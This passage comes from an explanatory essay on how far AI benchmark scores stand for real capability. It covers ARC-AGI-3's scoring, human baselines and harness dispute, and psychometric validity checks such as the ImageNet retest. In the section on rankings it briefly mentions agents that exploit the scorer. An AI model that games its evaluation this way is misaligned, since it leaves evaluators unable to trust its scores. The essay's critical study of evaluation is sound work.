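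Watson's advantage was a little smaller than this, because it sometimes hadn't found an answer by the time the host finished reading a short clue. Finding answers that quickly was also an achievement. But the match is weak evidence about whether Watson knew more than Jennings. A written test in which all three contestants answered every clue would have been better evidence.

### Translations judged one sentence at a time

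In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated news as well as people did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations. The raters knew both languages but scored each sentence on its own.

A translated sentence can be fine by itself and still not fit the article around it. In one article, the human translator used the same English name for a phone service throughout, while the machine translation used three. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice this inconsistency.

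In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested whether professional translators rated Microsoft's translations differently against human ones when they saw whole articles instead of single sentences. When judging how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, the translators preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that was not significant. With whole articles, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine one 37%, which was only just significant. They preferred the human translations for fluency in both cases.

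Professionals judged in both conditions, so their expertise can't explain why the result for meaning differed between them. Microsoft's claim was fairly well supported for the meaning of isolated sentences, but most news readers want whole articles. Neither result is evidence about current systems.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has led to disputes over its comparison with people and the software that connects a model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as the successor to its grid puzzles. Each item, called an environment, is a small game with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

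The player gets no instructions and has to discover what counts as winning. In one game, a blue shape and an orange shape mirror each other, so when the blue one moves three cells left, the orange one moves three cells right. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had worked out this rule by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, took 136 actions and never stated the rule.

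The benchmark is meant to measure skill at learning something new, which the Foundation divides into exploring, working out how the environment behaves, deciding what the goal is, and planning how to reach it. The games rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can bounce off each other. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. To keep the games different, the designers treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

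They also tried to rule out success by luck. They required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they accepted a higher rate for the first level of a game, which is deliberately easy. Few benchmarks include such a direct estimate of how often a system without the target capability would succeed. This estimate covers only random play, however, and a more systematic search could do better. In a 2025 preview contest, the two best entries won mainly by trying as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

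There are 135 environments. Anyone can play the 25 in the public set. The Foundation uses a semi-private set of 55 to test models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps another 55 for its own competition.

### Counting actions

The benchmark's metric is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that an agent completes, the score depends on the number of actions the agent took, a, and a human baseline, h:

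level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is one half and the agent scores 25%. With 100 actions it would score 4%. The Foundation stops an agent at about five times the human baseline to save money. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a model spends thinking before each move doesn't affect its score.

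The square is meant to penalise trial and error. Without it, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky exploit on one level from dominating the result. The paper gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which allows 132%.

Each environment's score is a weighted average of its level scores. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, because later levels require more understanding. In a game with five levels, the last one counts for a third of the total. A further cap limits an agent's score to the weighted share of the levels it has completed, so no environment score can exceed 100%. The benchmark score is the simple average over all environments.

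Suppose one agent finishes the first three of five levels as efficiently as the human baseline and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another agent finishes all five but takes twice as many actions on each, and scores 25%. The first agent scores higher even though only the second solved the game. This may be right if efficiency is the target, but a reader can't tell from a score of 40% how many games the system can solve.

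At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set, 0.50%. The Foundation compared this with a figure of 100% for people.

### What 100% for people means

The Foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without choosing them for any special skill. They tried about nine games in each 90-minute session. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and $5 for each game they solved. The paper reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants and the 135 games in the benchmark.

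Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. It sent the other games back to their developers for changes. The 100% figure follows from this selection rule. It means that for each game, some people solved it on their first try. The figure would still be 100% if eight out of ten people failed at each game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the Foundation's records of human play to estimate that an average tester would score 48% on the public set under the metric for models. This estimate is compatible with the 100% because it includes people who failed and takes the number of actions into account.

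The human baseline also comes only from people who completed the level. The Foundation ranks them by how many actions they took and uses the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. Suppose ten people try a game with a single level and five finish it, in 16, 18, 20, 40 and 50 actions, so the baseline is 20. The three fastest players score 100%, the other two score 25% and 16%, and the five who didn't finish score zero. The average for all ten is 34%, even though the game counts as one that people can solve.

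The launch comparison between people and machines used two different measures. The 100% is the share of games that at least two of ten people could solve, while the 0.50% is one system's average efficiency. A forum user, momom2, called the comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for trying out analyses until one gives the desired result. That seems too harsh, since the Foundation published its selection rule and its formula. The gap would have been large on any measure, because a system at 0.50% was solving almost nothing. The difference in measures matters more for stronger models, which can be much closer to an average person's score than to 100%.

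The pass mark is demanding for the same reason. The Foundation considers the benchmark beaten when a system is at least as efficient as the human baseline, averaged over the private games. The average person would fail by a wide margin if they did about as well on the private games as on the public ones. A system that learns as well as most people could also fail, so failing is weak evidence that a system falls short of ordinary human ability.

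OpenAI's estimate has limits too. The company stood to benefit from a low human figure, and its post doesn't explain how it treated people who gave up. Testers could leave a hard game for an easier one, and the payment of $5 per solved game encouraged this. The Foundation excluded some sessions from its analysis because people had rushed through the games in this way.

### The rule against special harnesses

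A language model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness sends it each frame, carries out the move it chooses and supplies a record of earlier turns. At launch, the Foundation announced that its official leaderboard would use no specially designed harness. Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools. According to the prompt, the model was playing a game, its goal was to win and its whole reply would be available to it on the next turn.

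The Foundation wanted to measure the model itself, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it for the games. To show how far such preparation could go, it released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. This is also why it doesn't accept scores from the public set on the official leaderboard.

The Foundation then looked at less blatant help, from harnesses that researchers built with three public games in mind and afterwards tried on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The Foundation concluded that a specially built harness helps in games its designers know but not in unfamiliar ones.

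The example is less clear than this suggests, because TR87 isn't one of the three games that the paper lists as the researchers' targets. If they hadn't worked on it, their harness helped greatly in one unfamiliar game and not at all in another, so the benefit did carry over, though unevenly. The example is better evidence for the Foundation's other conclusion, that models can read the grids, since the harness didn't change the format in which the model received them.

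François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, and his colleagues at the Foundation objected to preparation for ARC-AGI-3 in particular, whether through training on similar games or through a harness that contains strategies for them. But they were willing to test whatever a company offered through a general-purpose API, the interface that lets outside programs use a model. They expected the best general ideas from harnesses to become available through such APIs, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model and was later built into o1 by OpenAI.

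It was less clear how to treat an optional API setting that helps with long tasks of any kind. The wording of the standard prompt also mattered. In June 2026 ARC Prize reported that models from OpenAI and Google, unlike others, had replied with only a move. Since only the reply carried over to the next turn, these models had no notes to work from. ARC Prize changed the prompt to explicitly invite notes, but didn't retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from different conditions, even on the official leaderboard.

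### GPT-5.6 Sol and its missing memory

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private set. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the same set, and The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed the lead to better reasoning. OpenAI published its objection on July 29.

OpenAI's models generate private reasoning before they reply. In products such as ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, this reasoning can remain available to them on later turns. ARC Prize's harness discarded it after every move. The model still had access to its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

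The harness also limited the record to 175,000 characters and dropped the oldest part when the record exceeded that. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, only about 42 frames would fit, fewer than some levels require. OpenAI's products instead use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI reran the public games with both features switched on. The model scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. Nobody had given it strategies for the games, so this change differed from a harness that contains advice on how to win. OpenAI argued that the original score reflected the settings as well as the model. This seems right, since both runs used the same model and games, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and ARC Prize did not verify it.

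The 38.3% score was also close to OpenAI's estimate of 48% for an average tester on these games. It can't be compared with Opus 5's score of 30.2%, because Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games with the official harness.

A score on one set can't be converted to a score on the other either, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself on which set is harder. In the April 2026 version of its paper, it described the public games as easier for both people and machines. It repeated this in June, when Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private one. But in its *Official Testing Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, ARC Prize described the public set as harder and expected higher scores on the semi-private set, without giving a reason for the reversal. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, which fits the earlier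 description.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The remaining dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to the models through an older type of interface that lacked features available elsewhere. If it had, using the same harness for every model may have been unfair to those that depend more on the missing features.

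### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two set-ups, described in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The usual set-up, called the Standard harness, lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The new one, the Provider Adapter harness, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. All results below are for the semi-private set. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

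| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

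The harness made a bigger difference than the effort setting. Every run with the Provider Adapter scored above 96%, while the same model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses was smallest at the max setting, where it was still 36 points.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol explains part of this pattern, since a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't have to start again on every turn, but it doesn't fully explain the last row. With effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may be responsible, but ARC Prize published results only for the two features together. Astra also did better with the Standard harness at no effort than at low effort, which is odd. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of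 its thinking into its notes, which the Standard harness keeps, but nobody seems to have tested this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. That score was the best of six runs with the Provider Adapter and came from the high setting. The max setting scored 98.6%. ARC Prize's policy is to run each setting once, so the scores can't show whether high effort is really better than max. With 55 games in the set, failing completely at one game would lower the score by 1.8 points, more than the difference between these two runs. The highest of several scores tends to be a little too high, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, but here the choice of run changed the result by at most three points.

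Choosing the best run matters more with the Standard harness, where the scores differ more. ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. The two scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at max effort, and 54.8% and 99.9% at high effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Chollet gave the Standard figure as 66% in a post, while the published table lists 62.7%.

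All twelve runs exceeded the policy's spending limit of $10,000 per run, and the cheapest cost $17,332. ARC Prize had already noticed in June that a run had gone over the limit, and it planned to set a maximum for each game. Such limits are reasonable for a small nonprofit, but they are also a test condition, because a model stopped because of cost may score lower than one allowed to finish. Readers therefore need to know whether the limit applied.

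### Comparing Astra with people

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed people by the benchmark's measure of efficiency. It also found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, the model usually played about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

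Astra needed fewer actions than a person. This is much stronger evidence than the 99.9% alone, because a system that solved the games by trying everything would need far more actions than a person. Its notes also contained compact formulas for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the next steps in its plan.

Incentives may explain some of the difference. The human testers earned $5 for solving a game, however many actions they took, so they had no financial reason to save moves. Some restarted a level after finding the solution to solve it more efficiently, but others may have clicked around freely. The models had no information about how ARC Prize would score them either. But a model can spend a long time thinking before each move, while the testers had about 20 minutes for a whole game.

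Astra cost much more per game than a human tester. A tester cost about $12.78 per game before bonuses, while Astra's run with the Provider Adapter at max effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. This does not contradict the claim about learning, because the benchmark is meant to measure how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it uses. But "efficiency" here means only that Astra learned from fewer moves.

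### The case for each harness

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on two grounds. It gives every model the same interface, so scores are comparable across companies. It also provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. A model that loses track of the game has failed to write down something it needed. On this view, deciding what to remember is part of the capability being tested, and a harness that stores everything for the model supplies that part.

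OpenAI argues that a benchmark should test models as people use them. Users of ChatGPT and Codex get retained reasoning and compaction, and OpenAI trains its models to work with both. With the Standard harness, a model plays without memory it normally has. Its score may then depend on how well it works without that memory, which few users need to know. People who build their own software around the model may need to know, since they have to choose suitable settings themselves.

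The comparison with people gives OpenAI some further support. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure, so that neither has extra information or strategies. The testers in San Francisco could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that preserves a model's reasoning is closer to their conditions than one that discards it. The same argument counts against more elaborate harnesses. ARC Prize separately tried one that let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and search programs for the games. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

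Outsiders can't fully inspect a company's own harness. ARC Prize, for example, can't read the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics' complaints that the harness is proprietary and closed to rival developers, and that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. The complaint about access is a fair warning against comparing one company's best set-up with another's plain one. The complaint about prompts doesn't match ARC Prize's description of the harness, which adds memory but no advice about the games.

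ARC Prize decided to publish both results and label them, which seems the best solution because the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard score better shows whether a model can manage its own notes through a plain interface, and the Provider Adapter score better shows whether it can learn the games when its usual memory works. OpenAI's president suggested that Astra might be artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize did not claim that, and neither score is enough to determine whether it is.

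### Scores since October 2026

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness, despite the policy of labelling each result.

The column evidently mixes results from the two harnesses. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, but its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 comes from the official harness in July. In the column, OpenAI's score rises from 8% to almost 100% in two months. With the Standard harness, it rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but the rest of the apparent rise comes from the change of harness.

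*ARC Prize 2026*, a short news report (Faisal, 2026), gives the newest Standard scores: 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. If these figures are right, the order of the models depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 leads Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72% in ARC Prize's table, but trails it by about 11 points with the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 and Argon have almost the same score in the table, but are more than 30 points apart with the Standard harness.

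Faisal also reports the results of ARC Prize's annual competition, where entrants may build systems specially for the games. The winning team on ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. This score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard, because the competition uses a different set of games and entries have to run offline. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a paper in which they gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. Fox was also the lead author of the Duke harness. At launch, the Foundation had used that harness to argue against counting such aids on its official leaderboard, though it also said that research on harnesses was valuable in its own right.

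The best models score between 97% and 100% in ARC Prize's table when they use their own memory features, so the benchmark can no longer separate them under that condition. It can still separate them when they use the Standard harness. ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, that will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, and hopes to release it in early 2027.

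## Checking whether a score stands for the capability

People found most of the failures described so far by examining one benchmark at a time. A general method would let designers check a test before people rely on it. Psychologists have worked on such methods since the 1950s, but they still disagree about what a check has to show.

### Three accounts of validity

Some tests are easy to check because the tester can also measure the outcome that matters. An employer who uses a test to predict sales can wait a year and count the sales. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes this method from one suited to traits and abilities that have no single outcome to compare scores against.

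For those, they proposed looking at many relations at once. A theory of reasoning might predict that people who reason well also have good working memory, and that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. This set of expected relations is called a nomological network. If scores on a new reasoning test fit the expected pattern, this supports both the test and the theory. If they don't, the test, the theory or both need to change.

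In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick united the different kinds of validity under construct validity, which he argued underlies every interpretation of a score. He thought testers should ask whether all the evidence together supports the conclusions people draw from scores and the ways they use them, including the ethical consequences. Kane's chain of steps from a performance to a decision is a later version of this view.

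*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and higher temperatures make the mercury rise.

Suppose a company wants to choose a model to fill in tax forms and looks at scores on a reasoning benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl would have it ask whether the models that score well also do well on other tests that should correlate with reasoning. Messick would have it ask whether the evidence supports using the score for tax forms in particular, and how taxpayers would be affected if it doesn't. Borsboom and colleagues would require showing that the models have a capacity for reasoning and that this capacity produces the scores.

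### The case for a network of benchmarks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that benchmark designers should start from Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks, which define a capability such as reasoning by what it should and shouldn't be associated with. He considers the causal account too demanding for now, since it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. The behaviour researchers have traced to particular parts of a model is mostly narrow, such as adding numbers. He finds Messick's account more usable but too vague about what a test measures, because someone can examine every inference from a score without settling what "reasoning" means.

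He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human abilities. It has three levels, with narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. The designer first writes down which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other abilities, then builds and checks a benchmark for each task. An item for continuing sequences might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and a blank (21). Two independently built benchmarks of this task should give similar results. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, the designer tests many models and compares the correlations between abilities with the predicted ones.

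Giving one subject dozens of tests is easier with language models than with people, who rarely have the patience. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on construct validation, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

If the correlations don't match the predictions, the designer can blame either the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmarks first. But a designer who can revise both can make almost any result fit, so the method is much more convincing if the designer records the predictions before testing.

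A theory of human abilities may also be the wrong place to begin. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls it misguided to apply such a theory wholesale to language models, and reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to group benchmark results by abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may end up differing from the human one. But he chose the human theory partly so that "reasoning" would keep its ordinary meaning, and the more the network changes, the less it preserves that meaning.

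### What benchmark designers report

Most designers do nothing this elaborate. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model screened these and kept 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then narrowed them to 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

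The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure. They judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, often in areas like alignment, where benchmarks target things like "harmlessness". So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, but this could be just a statement that the tasks came from real programming work. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of something similar.

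These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether a definition is contested is partly a matter of opinion, more so than whether a paper reports a statistical test. Only 16.0% of the papers used such tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

That last figure matters even when a benchmark is used only to decide which of two models is better. Suppose both models would solve about 80% of items in the long run, and each is tested on 1,000 items. If their mistakes are unrelated, their scores can easily differ by up to 3.5 percentage points by chance. If they tend to fail the same items, the margin is smaller, but a reader can't tell how much smaller from the two scores alone.

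### Fresh items: the ImageNet retest

The most direct way to check whether a score depends on the particular items in a test is to make new items of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the retest mentioned earlier, did this. The researchers collected new pictures from Flickr, the website that ImageNet's pictures came from, dating from about the same period as the originals. As in the original procedure, online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that belonged to a named category. At least ten workers judged each picture. The researchers mixed in some of the original test pictures so that they could choose new ones that workers selected about as often as the originals. The new test had 10,000 pictures.

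The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the old scores predicted the new ones well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scores 80% on the old pictures scores about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scores 60% drops to about 46%. The order of the models hardly changed. The leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but they had been less than half a point apart.

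Chance can't explain the drop, since it moves a score on 10,000 pictures by about one point. Years of tuning to the old pictures probably can't either, since the later models had been tuned more and lost the least. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison couldn't detect. They suspected the choice of pictures instead, and built two more tests from the same collection to see how much that choice matters.

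| Pictures in the new test | Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three tests use correctly labelled pictures of the same categories from the same website. Yet average accuracy is 14 points lower on the hardest test than on the easiest, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks since AlexNet. None of the three results is the true accuracy at recognising objects, because nobody has defined which pictures that accuracy should cover.

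Fresh items can therefore show whether a ranking is stable, as well as expose memorised answers. But, as with GSM1k, they can't show how much of a model's score comes from training on items of the same kind.

### Why a ranking can hold when the scores do not

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the order. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each system has a skill s, and

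P(correct) = Φ(s − τ)

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose one system has a skill of 1 and another a skill of 0.5, and every picture has difficulty 0. They score 84% and 69%. If the difficulty of every picture rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 50%. Both scores fall substantially, but the better system stays ahead and loses less, as in the retest. The researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

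In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo concludes from the retest that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass", meaning that it can show which of two models is better without accurately measuring how capable either one is. That is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a change improved a model, but someone deciding whether a system is good enough to release needs to know how capable it is. A ranking doesn't provide this, since the best of several systems may still be inadequate.

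The ranking also fails when something raises one system's score more than another's. In the example, suppose the developer of the weaker system trains it on many similar pictures, which raises its skill on this test by 0.75 but does not improve it elsewhere. It now scores 89% and overtakes the better system. A retest with fresh pictures of the same kind would give the same wrong order, because the training helps there too. A stable ranking on fresh items is therefore evidence of how the systems rank on that kind of item, which may differ from how they rank on the target capability.

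Koyejo writes that such unequal preparation, agents that exploit the scorer, and saturation can all disrupt a ranking. Citing a 2026 study, Koyejo reports that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. Test conditions can also change a ranking, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 apparently did.

### Altered items

A tester can find out which features of a question a model's answer depends on by swapping names or reversing a claim. This check most resembles the causal account, since the tester changes one thing and observes the effect. But it covers only causes in the question, while Borsboom and colleagues require evidence about a cause in the system that answers.

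The altered problems have to be as difficult as the originals, which is hard to ensure. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. If a tester puts in larger numbers, a model may choose the right method and then get the arithmetic wrong. The failure shows that the original score didn't predict performance on problems with large numbers, but it doesn't show that the model reasons badly. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring side skills such as arithmetic separately. The same applies to answer formatting, since 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, which can be difficult for a model to produce.

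A model that answers every altered version correctly has passed a real test, but the test covers only the features that somebody thought to alter.

### Agreement with other tests

If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, a model that is above average on one should usually be above average on the other. Testers call this convergent validity. The scores should also correlate less with tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If mathematics scores correlated just as strongly with scores in history trivia, there would be no reason to say that they measure mathematics in particular.

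Kearns checked both conditions using the results of 4,395 models on the 19 available tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list had a correlation of 0.93, while a task about sports and one about working out who is lying had a correlation of only 0.11.

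Much of this agreement comes from model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate to some extent if the models range from small to large. When Kearns removed the part of each score that was predictable from size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a single factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspects that such factors largely reflect size.

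Two tests can also agree because they share a fault. If the same shortcut works on both, or a developer has trained the model on both, their agreement is not evidence that they measure the capability.

### The structured capabilities model

To separate capabilities from size, Kearns built what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. Its inputs are the models' scores and their sizes, meaning the number of parameters. It first converts each score to allow for guessing, so that 50% on a task with two answer choices counts as no success at all, and for the way that scores level off as they approach 100%. It then fits two relations at once:

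converted score = loadings × capabilities + task error

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

A loading measures how strongly a task depends on a capability. The task error accounts for quirks of a single task, such as confusing instructions. The remainder is the part of a capability that model size doesn't explain, so two models of the same size can differ in that capability. Kearns fixed only the number of capabilities, using a standard statistical rule to set it at five, and left the program to group the tasks.

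A conventional analysis of the same data, which used unconverted scores and no information about model size, produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The structured model found three main capabilities, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. One mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects. Another mattered for sarcasm and judgements about causes. The smallest mattered for tasks with many steps, where it showed up mostly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion created by model size.

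The comparison doesn't quite support that, because the two analyses differ in both the information about size and the conversion of the scores. Kearns also ran a version with converted scores and no information about size, and found almost the same three capabilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The conversion therefore seems to have broken up the general factor. Including size adds something, since it improved two standard measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but all three capabilities in the structured model still correlate with size, so they are far from completely separated from it.

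Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predict performance on a task not used to estimate them. For each of the 19 tasks, the program estimated capabilities from the other 18. It then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to fit how the capabilities relate to those scores, and predicted the highest 20%. Kearns compared the structured model mainly with a method that compresses the scores without allowing for task error. The average squared error, on the converted scale, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the compression method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

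The structured model's advantage over its rival is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a fair coin flipped 19 times would come up heads at least 12 times about 18% of the time. One task accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. Without that task, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is good evidence that results on some tasks help predict results on others. But every task came from the same multiple-choice collection, and the method needed most of the models' scores on the "unseen" task before it could predict the rest. It has not yet been shown to predict results on an entirely different kind of test, let alone useful work.

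### Results in real work

Finding out whether a score predicts useful work requires measuring the work. In the standard study Cronbach and Meehl describe, the tester gives the test, independently measures the outcome for the same subjects, and computes the correlation. METR did a rare study of this kind for AI, comparing automatic scores with the verdicts of maintainers, the people who decide what code to accept. Only 31.2% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

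Such a study can show that a score is useful without showing that it measures the capability in its name. Larger models do better at most tasks, so a poor test of reasoning may predict success at tax forms only because both improve with model size. The prediction will then fail for a small model trained heavily on the test. Evidence from one job may not apply to another, and the measure of work quality can also be unreliable, as the maintainers' verdicts on human patches were.

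How much this evidence matters depends on the decision. Koyejo points out that a developer who misreads a benchmark usually loses some training time, but when an unready system passes a threshold for release, other people bear the consequences. A regulator often can't run a pilot before committing itself, as a company can, and developers will optimise for whatever test the rules name. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help classify which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A reliable ranking isn't enough for that classification, because it depends on how capable a model is, not just on whether it is more capable than others.

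### Whether a finite test can stand for general ability

All these checks assume that there is a definite capability for the score to stand for. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) denies this for benchmarks of general abilities such as "language understanding". The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are an odd assortment, including one for carrots and one for tall things, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability, just as adding more rooms would not make the museum complete.

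They argue that real benchmarks have the same faults. The makers of GLUE, a test of general language understanding, informally asked colleagues for task ideas, received about 30, and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. All the tasks are in English, and none systematically tests what speakers mean beyond what they literally say. ImageNet's creators spoke of mapping the whole world of objects, but 45% of the pictures in one version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Reading a high score as general ability therefore means relying on a choice of content that nobody justified.

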